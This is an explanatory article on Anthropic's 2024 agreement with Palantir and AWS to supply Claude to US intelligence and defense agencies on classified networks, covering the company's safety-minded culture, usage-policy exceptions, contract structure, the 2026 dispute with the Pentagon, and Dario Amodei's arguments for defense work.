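# Anthropic's Palantir and AWS partnership for classified government use, and its safety-minded staff

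## Anthropic, Palantir and classified computing before the deal

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a set of large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer). In November 2024 it agreed to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Claude ran on classified military systems until the Pentagon finished removing it in October 2026. The arrangement drew attention largely because Anthropic's founders and early staff feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Few of them objected publicly when the company began selling to the military.

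### The break with OpenAI

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei became president. Dario Amodei gave the founders' account of the company's origins in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that in 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues were measuring what are now called scaling laws, which describe how models trained with a fairly simple method improve at cognitive tasks of every kind as computing power and data increase. The models they measured cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and they forecast that the trend would hold for models costing billions. If it did, the technology would transform the economy, and they realized for the first time that it would also have serious consequences for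 national security.

Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders mostly accepted the forecast, but that his group left because it thought they did not take the implications seriously. The implications were that such models are hard to predict and control, and that people, companies and states would all find uses for them. Amodei was speaking after the Palantir deal, when he had some reason to stress national security, so the emphasis may partly reflect hindsight.

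Other accounts emphasize different reasons for Dario Amodei's departure from OpenAI. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he cited distrust and dishonesty, and he has said that disagreement over safety alone would not have made him leave. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, drew on interviews with current and former staff of both companies and also described a long rivalry over power and credit. Amodei fought to keep Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, off the language-model project, and in late 2020 he refused to stay unless he could report directly to the board.

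The Journal describes two episodes relevant to the later government work. In 2016 Amodei argued with Brockman over whom AI developers should warn about the speed of progress. Amodei thought that on sensitive matters they should tell the government before the public. In 2017 Brockman raised the idea of selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be "tantamount to treason", and he considered quitting. In this account, he objected to arming his country's rivals, and nothing suggests that he objected to having governments as customers.

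In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, while a "public-good" company does safety research and addresses the wider dangers and opportunities of the technology. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

Anthropic's legal form reflects some of that thinking. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose and whose directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This gives its board stronger legal grounds than an ordinary board has for turning down profitable work. But the form does not settle which work serves the public, so directors could cite the same purpose to accept or refuse a military contract.

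### What "safety-minded" means

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and forum writers who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) shows most clearly what its members at the company believed. Anthropic expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and gave two reasons to fear the result. The technical reason was that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and a developer may be unable to catch the errors of a system more capable than its maker, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The social reason was that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems.

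Anthropic concluded from this that careful people had to build such systems, though others might conclude that nobody should. It argued that many of the worst problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers confined to small ones would be studying the wrong thing. Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could itself speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It also allowed that the problem might have no solution, in which case its job would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

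Anthropic could point to the first Claude as an early case in which caution had hurt it commercially. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come to dominate the market. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race.

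This reasoning doesn't rule out military or intelligence customers. Google employees protested a Pentagon contract in 2018 because many of them did not want their work used in war. Safety-minded employees in Anthropic's sense worry instead that humans will lose control of AI or that reckless people will get it first. Someone with that worry could oppose anything that draws militaries into a race, or could prefer that the Pentagon buy from the most careful supplier. Employees who fear AI therefore won't necessarily oppose military contracts as those at Google did.

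### How well the label fits the workforce

The evidence about Anthropic's early staff is fairly good. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the first employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product.

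Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from early 2026, lists the ties to effective altruism in more detail. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two of the movement's central institutions. Ben Mann, one of the seven founders, published a post in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the early employee Amanda Askell signed a public pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and all seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Nearly 30 employees, three of them recruiters, registered for a single effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

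The thirty people at the conference were by then about one percent of Anthropic's staff. Attendance surely undercounts the employees sympathetic to effective altruism, but Transformer could only estimate that "dozens, if not hundreds" of others had signed the giving pledge. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's leaders play down the connection. Daniela Amodei has said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", and Askell has said that it is not a theme of the organization. Karnofsky was more forthcoming on LessWrong, a forum popular with the AI safety community, where he wrote that many of Anthropic's employees were "socially integrated" into that community.

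Anthropic's growth is the larger difficulty. The company had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 by the time of a later Fortune profile, with much of the hiring in sales and support. By September 2026 it had about 5,300. Its headcount when it signed with Palantir was therefore between the first two figures. At least 3,000 of its September 2026 employees had joined after the deal became public, so they had accepted jobs at a company that did defense work, whatever their views of it.

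Three former employees and two others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Its executives maintain that the culture survives. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, at the stock market debut in November 2026, said an "obsession with safety" had been in the company's DNA from the start. "Safety-minded" is therefore a sound description of the founders and the few hundred people around them, but a much less reliable one of the company in 2026. The evidence includes no survey of what the staff believed at any date.

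### Palantir and Amazon Web Services

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded Palantir in 2003. In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm affiliated with the CIA, invested about $2 million and introduced the company to intelligence analysts, whose demands shaped the software for the next two years. Palantir's software combines data that its customers already hold. An agency may keep travel records, phone records and informants' reports in separate databases, and the software lets an analyst search them together and see the links between people, places and events. The company sells it as Gotham to military, intelligence and police customers, and as Foundry to businesses and civilian agencies. Its newer product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (Palantir AIP), lets an agency's staff apply language models to the agency's own data. AIP needs a language model, which a company like Anthropic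 could supply.

By 2013, according to a leaked document, at least 12 groups within the US government used Palantir, including the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Marine Corps and the Department of Homeland Security. Much of the hostility to the company stems from its work for such customers. Critics argue that its software makes surveillance easier, and that combining scattered records exposes people in ways that no single database does. Civil liberties groups describe its police tools as predictive policing, a label that Karp, the chief executive, rejects. Palantir's defenders reply that it does not collect the data and that customers keep control of what they put in. Thiel said in 2013 that the aim was to "reduce terrorism while preserving civil liberties". Palantir was one of the most contentious partners in the software industry for Anthropic, whose staff worried about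 the misuse of powerful technology.

AWS, which rents out computing power and storage, was a less controversial partner. In 2013 it won a contract to build a private cloud for the CIA, and it has since opened separate groups of data centers, called "regions", for sensitive unclassified, secret and top secret government data. Fortune reported that by September 2023 Amazon, its parent company, was also among the investors that had put billions into Anthropic.

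### Classified networks and Impact Levels

The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. Officials mark it "confidential" if they would expect damage, "secret" if serious damage, and "top secret" if exceptionally grave damage. Agencies keep secret and top secret material on separate networks, which only people with the right clearance may use. Many of these systems are air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks.

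This rules out the normal way of using a language model. When a member of the public uses Claude, the question travels over the internet to servers that run the model for Anthropic. An analyst cannot send a secret document out of the protected network, so engineers have to install a copy of the model on computers inside it, where Anthropic cannot reach the model.

Before any cloud service may hold Pentagon data, it needs approval at the appropriate Impact Level. The scale in use has four steps:

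- Impact Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information.
- Impact Level 4 covers unclassified information that the law still requires agencies to protect.
- Impact Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including data in national security systems.
- Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified data up to "secret".

Top secret systems fall outside the scale and have their own approvals. Earning approval takes time, money and cleared staff, and a young AI company had few people with clearances. Palantir and AWS had already earned approval for their systems, so a model running on them could reach classified users far sooner than one whose maker started from nothing. The Palantir platform that eventually hosted Claude had clearance up to "secret", according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*.

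An Impact Level certifies how well a system protects data, but it does not limit what an analyst may do with the data or the model.

### Usage policies and technical blocks

Any of those limits that Anthropic sets come from its usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may not do with Claude. The policy forbids uses such as designing weapons and running disinformation campaigns. A customer who breaks the rules breaches the contract, and Anthropic can suspend the account or end the agreement.

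With a technical block, the developer instead trains the model to refuse certain requests or adds a filter that stops them. Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations the example of someone who claims to be taking a virology course at Stanford and asks how to make a particular plasmid, a small loop of DNA. The model has only the conversation to go on in determining whether the student is real. Blocks suit dangers of this kind, where the information is harmful in almost anyone's hands. They are much less useful where the harm depends on the customer's purpose. A request to summarize a thousand intercepted messages looks the same whether foreign agents or American protesters wrote them, and the model can't check the legal authority behind it, so the company has to rely mostly on its contract.

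Contracts have their own weaknesses. The first is that their wording needs interpretation. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on what illegal surveillance of Americans means. The second is that a supplier can enforce only what it can see. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic always monitors how people use its models, so that it can use early signs of abuse in one model to anticipate abuse of the next. It cannot do that on an air-gapped network. A refusal trained into the model stays in the model there, but the usage policy depends on the customer's good faith or on someone inside the network willing to report a breach. Anthropic can also change the policy without changing the model, as it did in June 2024, when it announced the first exceptions for selected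 government agencies.

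## The November 2024 agreement and its terms

### The June 2024 exceptions

The government exceptions first appeared in Anthropic's June 2024 post *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*. The post mainly announced that government buyers could get Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through AWS, either in GovCloud, the AWS region for sensitive unclassified work, or in a software marketplace for the intelligence agencies. Most of the uses it suggested were civilian, such as better services for citizens and quicker review of documents. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, that it began building the partnerships and approvals for government work in 2023.

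Anthropic also disclosed in the post that it had written exceptions to its usage policy so that "carefully selected government agencies" could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomats to prevent or deter them.

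Agencies needed an exception because Anthropic's ordinary rules prohibited this work. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6, barred customers from using Claude to track a person's location or communications without consent, and much intelligence analysis consists of reading the communications of people who have not consented. Anthropic confirmed in its complaint that civilian customers may not use Claude to analyze even lawfully collected foreign intelligence, and that an addendum for government customers lifts this restriction.

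All other restrictions in the policy were to stay in force. In the June post, Anthropic listed those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A companion help center page added domestic surveillance to the list.

The full rules behind these headings fit military customers awkwardly. The weapons rule barred customers from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons. It did not mention firing them or choosing targets, although Anthropic's summary in the post covered weapons "use". Another rule barred customers from facilitating any act of violence against people or property, which, read literally, would exclude most of what an army does. The surveillance rule covered facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications", a phrase Anthropic did not define. To learn how far these rules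 applied, a military customer would have had to check its contract or ask Anthropic.

The general policy of 2024 also contained no explicit rule on autonomous weapons or on mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed about. Anthropic maintains in its complaint that the policy has always prohibited both, which is a fair interpretation of its broader bans on weapons and tracking. The contracts may have been more specific. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as an undisputed fact that the Pentagon's version of the policy always contained both prohibitions.

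Anthropic alone decided which agencies qualified. The policy let it tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judged that the remaining restrictions and other safeguards were adequate to address the possible harms. Its help page listed some of the factors it would weigh, including the agency's willingness to maintain a dialogue with the company. Anthropic set no minimum standard and did not commit to naming the agencies it approved. It also introduced foreign intelligence analysis with "for example", so outsiders could not tell whether this was the only exception. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still has the clause on tailored government contracts.

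The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. The next level covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show a low level of autonomy. Every Claude model on sale in 2024 was at ASL-2 or below, so the limit excluded none of them, but Anthropic would have to decide again before giving agencies a more dangerous model on these terms.

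### The announcement of November 7

Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with AWS in a joint press release on Thursday, November 7, 2024. The partnership gave US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir AIP. Claude had already become available in AIP on AWS earlier that month, so the companies must have done the technical work, and presumably settled the terms, by the first days of November.

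Agencies would use Claude through Amazon SageMaker, the AWS service for running machine-learning models, in a Palantir environment with IL6 accreditation. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, grants that accreditation, and the companies pointed out that few others had it. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Claude was also available above IL6's "secret" limit, through Amazon's cloud for top secret work.

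The companies said Claude would process large amounts of complex data, find patterns and trends, and help staff review and prepare documents. It would also help officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". Most of this is ordinary office and analytical work, and the companies did not mention targeting, weapons or cyber operations in their list of uses. But a time-sensitive situation in a defense agency could well be a military operation in progress, and the companies did not exclude that.

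The release also did not mention the usage policy or the June exceptions, so someone who read only the release would not have known that Anthropic placed any restrictions on the agencies. An Anthropic employee who checked internally said publicly that the June terms still covered the Palantir partnership.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the most ambitious claims, promising "decision advantage" for the agencies' "most critical missions". He said Palantir was proud to be the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments. As evidence, he cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents running on AIP and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He said Palantir was now offering the same "asymmetric AI advantage" to the US government "and its allies". The rest of the release concerned only American agencies, and the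 companies did not say which allies he meant.

Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified environments. She predicted that Claude would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis", help officials make decisions and make departments more efficient. Dave Levy, who ran AWS's global public-sector business, spoke in general terms about innovation and secure cloud services. None of Anthropic's founders was quoted, and Jensen did not connect the deal to the company's fears about AI.

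Sankar's example came from insurance, and Anthropic's usage policy listed insurance underwriting among its high-risk fields. In those fields, a qualified professional had to review Claude's advice or decisions before they reached a consumer or settled anything about an individual. The list also covered law, health care, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and journalism, but not intelligence or military work. If Anthropic wanted an equivalent rule for analysts on a secret network, it would have had to put one in the contract.

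Other AI companies were moving toward defense at the same time. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules to permit Pentagon work and appointed a former National Security Agency director to its board. Scale AI was offering Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's Llama model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). President Biden had encouraged such work in October with a national security memorandum that the White House said would "galvanize" federal adoption of AI for national security.

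Anthropic claims to be the first "frontier" developer, meaning one of the companies with the most capable models, to put its models on classified networks. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, already had a chatbot called CentGPT on a secret network before Claude, as its chief technology officer had said in October, but CentGPT grew out of a Pentagon project and so does not contradict Anthropic's claim. In its complaint, Anthropic added that in 2024 it had also worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a top secret environment.

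Donald Trump had won the presidential election two days before the announcement. The exceptions Anthropic had written depended on an agency's legal authority and on Anthropic's own judgment of the agency. From January, a new administration would run those agencies and interpret that authority.

### How an analyst's question reaches Claude

Suppose an analyst at a defense agency has 300 secret reports about a foreign network of front companies that ship missile parts. The analyst wants to know which companies appear in several reports and who connects them. The June exceptions clearly allow this use. Anthropic and Palantir named the components of their system but did not describe how data moves between them. Software of this kind normally works as follows.

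1. The analyst types the question into Palantir AIP on a computer attached to the agency's secret network. Palantir's software has access to the reports and works out which of them the analyst has permission to see.
2. AIP searches those reports and selects the passages most likely to bear on the question. It combines them with the question and with instructions that Palantir's engineers or the agency's staff wrote in advance.
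3. AIP passes the combined text to Claude through SageMaker. This copy of Claude runs on AWS infrastructure inside Palantir's IL6 environment, so the reports never leave the protected network.
4. Claude generates an answer, perhaps a table of companies and the people behind each. SageMaker returns it to AIP, which displays it to the analyst.
5. The analyst checks the table against the reports and decides what to include in an assessment for a commander or policymaker.

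None of this runs on Anthropic's own computers, and Palantir's software performs most of it. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models such as Claude usually make up about 10 to 20 percent of a customized application. Palantir often uses them to make its programs easier to operate, or for particular searches through data that a fixed set of rules would handle badly. Albergotti cited the percentage to argue that people were exaggerating Claude's military importance, but he does not explain what it measures. Even a small share of the software can be the part that matters most to the analyst, and The Information reported in March 2026 that Palantir's customers had used Anthropic's models to find patterns across large volumes of classified data, much as in this example.

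The analyst might next use the same systems to ask for a ranking of the front companies' warehouses by how much a strike on each would slow the shipments. This could count as foreign intelligence analysis, since the answer comes from reports about a foreign network. It could equally count as a battlefield management application or as weapons use, both of which remained off limits. Anthropic published no definition that would settle which category applies.

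If some of the people in the reports are Americans, the ban on domestic surveillance may apply as well. In both cases the answer depends on the agreements between the parties.

### Whose contract binds whom

The analyst's agency has a contract with Palantir, which sells it AIP. Palantir has an agreement with Anthropic to use Claude and relies on AWS for computing. The agency probably had no agreement with Anthropic in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic offered its technology to the Pentagon through Palantir that year and began working with the Pentagon directly only in 2025. In its complaint, Anthropic dates its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to 2025.

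24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Deemed a ‘National Security Threat’* (2026) describes Palantir as the prime contractor and Anthropic as its subcontractor. An investment site is a weak source on how a defense contract is structured, and the companies did not use those terms in their release, but the description fits the other evidence.

In most military subcontracting, the government imposes conditions on the prime contractor, which passes them on to its suppliers. Anthropic, as a supplier, needed its usage policy to pass the other way, through Palantir to the agency. Palantir's agreement to the policy is reasonably well documented, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Pentagon's "platform partners", the companies through whose software it used Claude, had agreed to it.

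It is less clear whether an agency had to follow the policy, because that depended on what Palantir wrote into its contract with that agency. If the contract included Anthropic's restrictions, an analyst who broke them would put the agency in breach. If it did not, the analyst could put Palantir in breach of its promise to Anthropic without putting the agency in breach. Anthropic states in its complaint that the Pentagon had "previously agreed" to the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. By then Anthropic had dealt directly with the Pentagon, so the statement may refer to terms agreed in 2025 rather than 2024.

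Anthropic also sells Claude to federal customers on plainer terms through Carahsoft, which resells software to public agencies. Under terms Anthropic has published for such sales, the customer orders from the reseller but makes its promises to Anthropic, including a promise to obey the laws that apply to its use of the service. An agency that bought this way could not claim that the restrictions bound only the two contractors.

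Palantir was also an unlikely company to pass another company's restrictions on to the government. Albergotti wrote that Palantir, as a matter of principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. Anthropic was relying on Palantir to accept limits that Palantir would not have imposed itself, and to make them effective with customers whose goodwill it had spent two decades earning. By early 2026, Palantir was holding regular check-ins with Anthropic.

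Anthropic's usual remedy for a violation is to cut off access, which would also have been awkward here. Even if Anthropic had learned of a violation, it would have had to act against Palantir, its contractual partner. Unless the agreement allowed Anthropic to suspend a single agency, a suspension could have cut off others that had done nothing wrong.

The selection of agencies raises a similar problem. In June Anthropic had described a process in which it would judge each agency's mission, legal authority and willingness to talk. Palantir already had customers throughout the intelligence and defense agencies, and in November the companies offered Claude to those agencies as a group. The companies have not said whether Anthropic approved each agency before Palantir switched Claude on, or approved a category of customers and left the rest to Palantir.

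### What the companies did not publish

Anthropic and Palantir never published the price, the names of the agencies or the text of the contract. The release ends with Palantir's standard legal warnings to investors, which mention "the amount and the terms of the contract" without giving either. The companies did not say how long the agreement would last or what either side could do if Anthropic changed its policy. They also did not publish the addendum for government customers, which contains the exact wording of the exceptions.

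In November 2024, outsiders therefore had to judge the deal from a press release, Anthropic's general usage policy and its summaries of the exceptions to that policy. So did most of Anthropic's staff, unless the company showed them more.

In 2026 the lawsuit filled some of the gaps by putting statements about the terms into court records. The court's order confirms that intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024. It also shows that the terms had loosened by January 2026, when the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence. In a June 2024 post, Anthropic had listed "malicious cyber operations" among the uses that would stay forbidden. Few readers of that post would have guessed that the ban left room for hacking by the Pentagon,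 though Anthropic could argue that a lawful military operation is not malicious.

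## Why Anthropic's leadership wanted defense work

When Anthropic announced the Palantir deal in November 2024, it explained what agencies would gain from Claude, but not why a company worried about catastrophe should want them as customers. Dario Amodei has since answered that question at length, but mostly in 2026, when he was defending Anthropic against the Pentagon and had reason to emphasize how much it had done for national security. The best evidence of what he thought before the deal is an essay he published a month earlier.

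### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty. But he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy or peace, and he expected it to improve propaganda and surveillance, "both major tools in the autocrat's toolkit". He therefore thought democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, his term for systems so capable and numerous that he compared them to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

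Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, a research organization that advises on defense. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority" while offering the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace program. The remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough, and that the plan would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments.

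A reader in November 2024 could have worked out from this why Amodei would favor the deal. But he was writing about systems that did not yet exist, while Anthropic was offering agencies a model to search and summarize documents. That work could help the coalition only indirectly, by giving agencies practice with AI and Anthropic a place on classified networks. Amodei has also put more weight on blocking the sale of chips and chip-making tools to China, which in January 2026 he called "perhaps the most important single action we can take".

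In July 2025, when Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, it wrote that democracies had to maintain "technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse". After the Paris AI summit that February, it had said that governments were neglecting several subjects, including the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI. Later in 2025 it also said that it wanted to maintain "America's lead in AI", a narrower aim than keeping a coalition of democracies ahead.

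Amodei gave his fullest account in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that Anthropic considered it important to supply American and allied intelligence and defense agencies because it wanted to help democracies resist autocracies. He gave high priority to defending Ukraine and Taiwan, and he wanted democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. He argued that a country without comparable AI could not match an attacker's drones or keep up with its cyberattacks. He also feared that a lead in AI could keep growing, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

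By then he had become more worried about democracies too. In 2024 he was somewhat optimistic that if democracies led in AI, the technology would also favor democracy within countries. In 2026 he ranked democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he feared. AI tools take few people to operate, so a government could use them against its own population without the cooperation such abuses normally require. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He therefore wanted a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and proposed that democracies use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

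When the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum the next month, Amodei again argued, in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), that it was of "existential importance" for America and its fellow democracies to defend themselves with AI. In June 2026, after the break with the Pentagon, *Policy on the AI Exponential* developed his proposed coalition into something close to a military alliance. He proposed that its members together ensure enough production of AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses, share intelligence, and renounce AI-powered repression at home.

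Some people who share Anthropic's fears criticized the strategy. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A lead in powerful AI is useful only to a country that can control the AI, and Anthropic itself said nobody yet knew how to do that. Trying to outpace China by scaling quickly could also cause the kind of race between nations that the company had warned about in 2023. Amodei responds that China would not stop if democracies did. He says he is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, except perhaps on biological weapons, so he would rather slow China by withholding chips than by negotiating.

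Other critics reject his division of the world into democracies and autocracies. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called this view "shockingly simplistic" and objected that Amodei was strengthening the military of a president who had just invaded a sovereign country. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that some critics pointed to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

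Amodei concedes part of this, writing in January that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding. In a CBS interview on February 27, 2026 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), he said that Anthropic was serving national security and not "a particular administration". But supplying the Pentagon means supplying the administration that runs it. If that administration is the danger, Amodei's case depends on the limits that Anthropic, Congress and the courts can enforce.

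Later events could settle some of this, but Anthropic had to act on a forecast in 2024. Amodei's case would look strong if the United States and its allies used a lead in AI to deter an attack on Taiwan, while courts and legislatures prevented them from using the same tools at home. It would look badly mistaken if a democratic government used those tools against its own citizens, or if competition with China led either side to deploy a system it could not control.

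### Influence over the terms of use

According to the New Yorker, Amodei thought that entering early would give Anthropic influence over the terms on which the military used AI. This was a reason for Anthropic to be among the first to supply the Pentagon, whereas the argument about democracies explains only why someone should. None of the executives quoted in the November 2024 press release mentioned such influence.

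For the plan to work, the military's rules for AI had to be unsettled enough for a supplier to influence them, and officials had to value Claude enough to accept conditions on it rather than lose it. Anthropic did get onto military networks early, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report, partly credits Amazon, whose investment and existing classified cloud eased the way. Military users also came to value Claude, according to Amodei, who told CBS that uniformed officers had said losing it would set them back six to 12 months, or longer.

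The July 2025 agreement also gave Anthropic regular contact with the people who might write the rules. The company's staff were to work with defense experts on hostile uses of AI and to exchange technical insights with the Pentagon.

But a supplier has this bargaining power only while its customer lacks good alternatives. By February 2026, Pentagon officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. A supplier may also change more than its customer does. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported in October that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with its government models. The source attributed the change to improvements in the capability and reliability of AI across the industry. That may be true, but it is hard for outsiders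 to tell whether Anthropic was instead adapting to what its customer wanted.

Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having such influence. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks with Anthropic, argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it used the technology. The CBS interviewer made a similar point to Amodei, saying that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that a general understands how an aircraft works, while AI is new and changing much faster. He added that a private company may choose what it sells, and that a government that disliked Anthropic's conditions could buy from someone else. He agreed that it was "not tenable in the long term" for a company and the Pentagon to argue over such questions, and he wanted Congress to settle them.

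This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's right to set conditions, but it weakens the case that the conditions would influence anyone, because a government that can easily buy elsewhere has little reason to accept them. Amodei narrowed the claim further in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), where he wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that Anthropic's concerns related only to "high-level usage areas". On that view, Anthropic could hope to influence at most a few categories of use, and commanders would decide everything within them.

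The strategy would have succeeded if the Pentagon had adopted Anthropic's limits as its own or required them of other suppliers. The outcome in 2026 was much closer to failure, in which the Pentagon would replace Anthropic with companies that asked for fewer limits.

### The state will obtain powerful AI anyway

Some supporters of the work doubted that refusing it would accomplish anything. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the deal in November 2024 partly by arguing that nobody could realistically keep the US government from using AI. A stronger version of this view is that a government unable to buy advanced AI would take it, perhaps by nationalizing the AI labs.

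In March 2026, Palantir's Alex Karp argued that AI companies that refused to work with the military would bring nationalization on themselves (Fortune, 2026). Karp had a commercial interest in saying so, because a break between Anthropic and the Pentagon threatened the Palantir products that relied on Claude.

The Pentagon did threaten compulsion in February 2026. Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Experts disagreed about whether the law could apply. The threat gives Karp's prediction some support because it shows that officials were willing to consider taking what a company would not sell them. But Anthropic had already been supplying them for more than a year. Cooperation had not protected the company, and may have made the threat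 more likely by giving officials time to become dependent on Claude. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI, which is nearly the opposite of nationalization.

The argument has a more general weakness, which is that anyone with a competitor can use it to justify supplying almost anything. Tegmark has described a camp in the AI safety community that reasons this way. Its members believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable, and conclude that their own group should be the one to build it.

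The argument also fits badly with what Amodei says about Claude's value. If officers would lose six to 12 months without Claude, the Pentagon could not easily have obtained the same capability from another company, and a refusal in 2024 might have slowed it down. A defender could reply that a year's delay matters less than which company supplies the military afterwards, and that a careful supplier would attach conditions. But this reply works only if the military keeps to those conditions, which makes it a version of the influence argument.

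The government's response when an important laboratory refuses would test the argument. If the government seized the laboratory or compelled it to cooperate, Karp would have been right. If it bought an equally good model elsewhere, refusal would have been safer than Karp feared but would have achieved little. Refusal would have restrained the government only if it had to make do with a clearly worse model.

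### Revenue and standing in Washington

Anthropic's leaders say much less about money. Amodei admitted on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder. He was speaking of the whole business, not defense in particular. The remark appears in an updated version of a Fortune (2025) article.

The known sums are modest. The July 2025 agreement is worth up to $200 million over two years, but the government is not obliged to spend that much. The next month, Anthropic agreed to provide Claude to civilian agencies for $1 each. By comparison, Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

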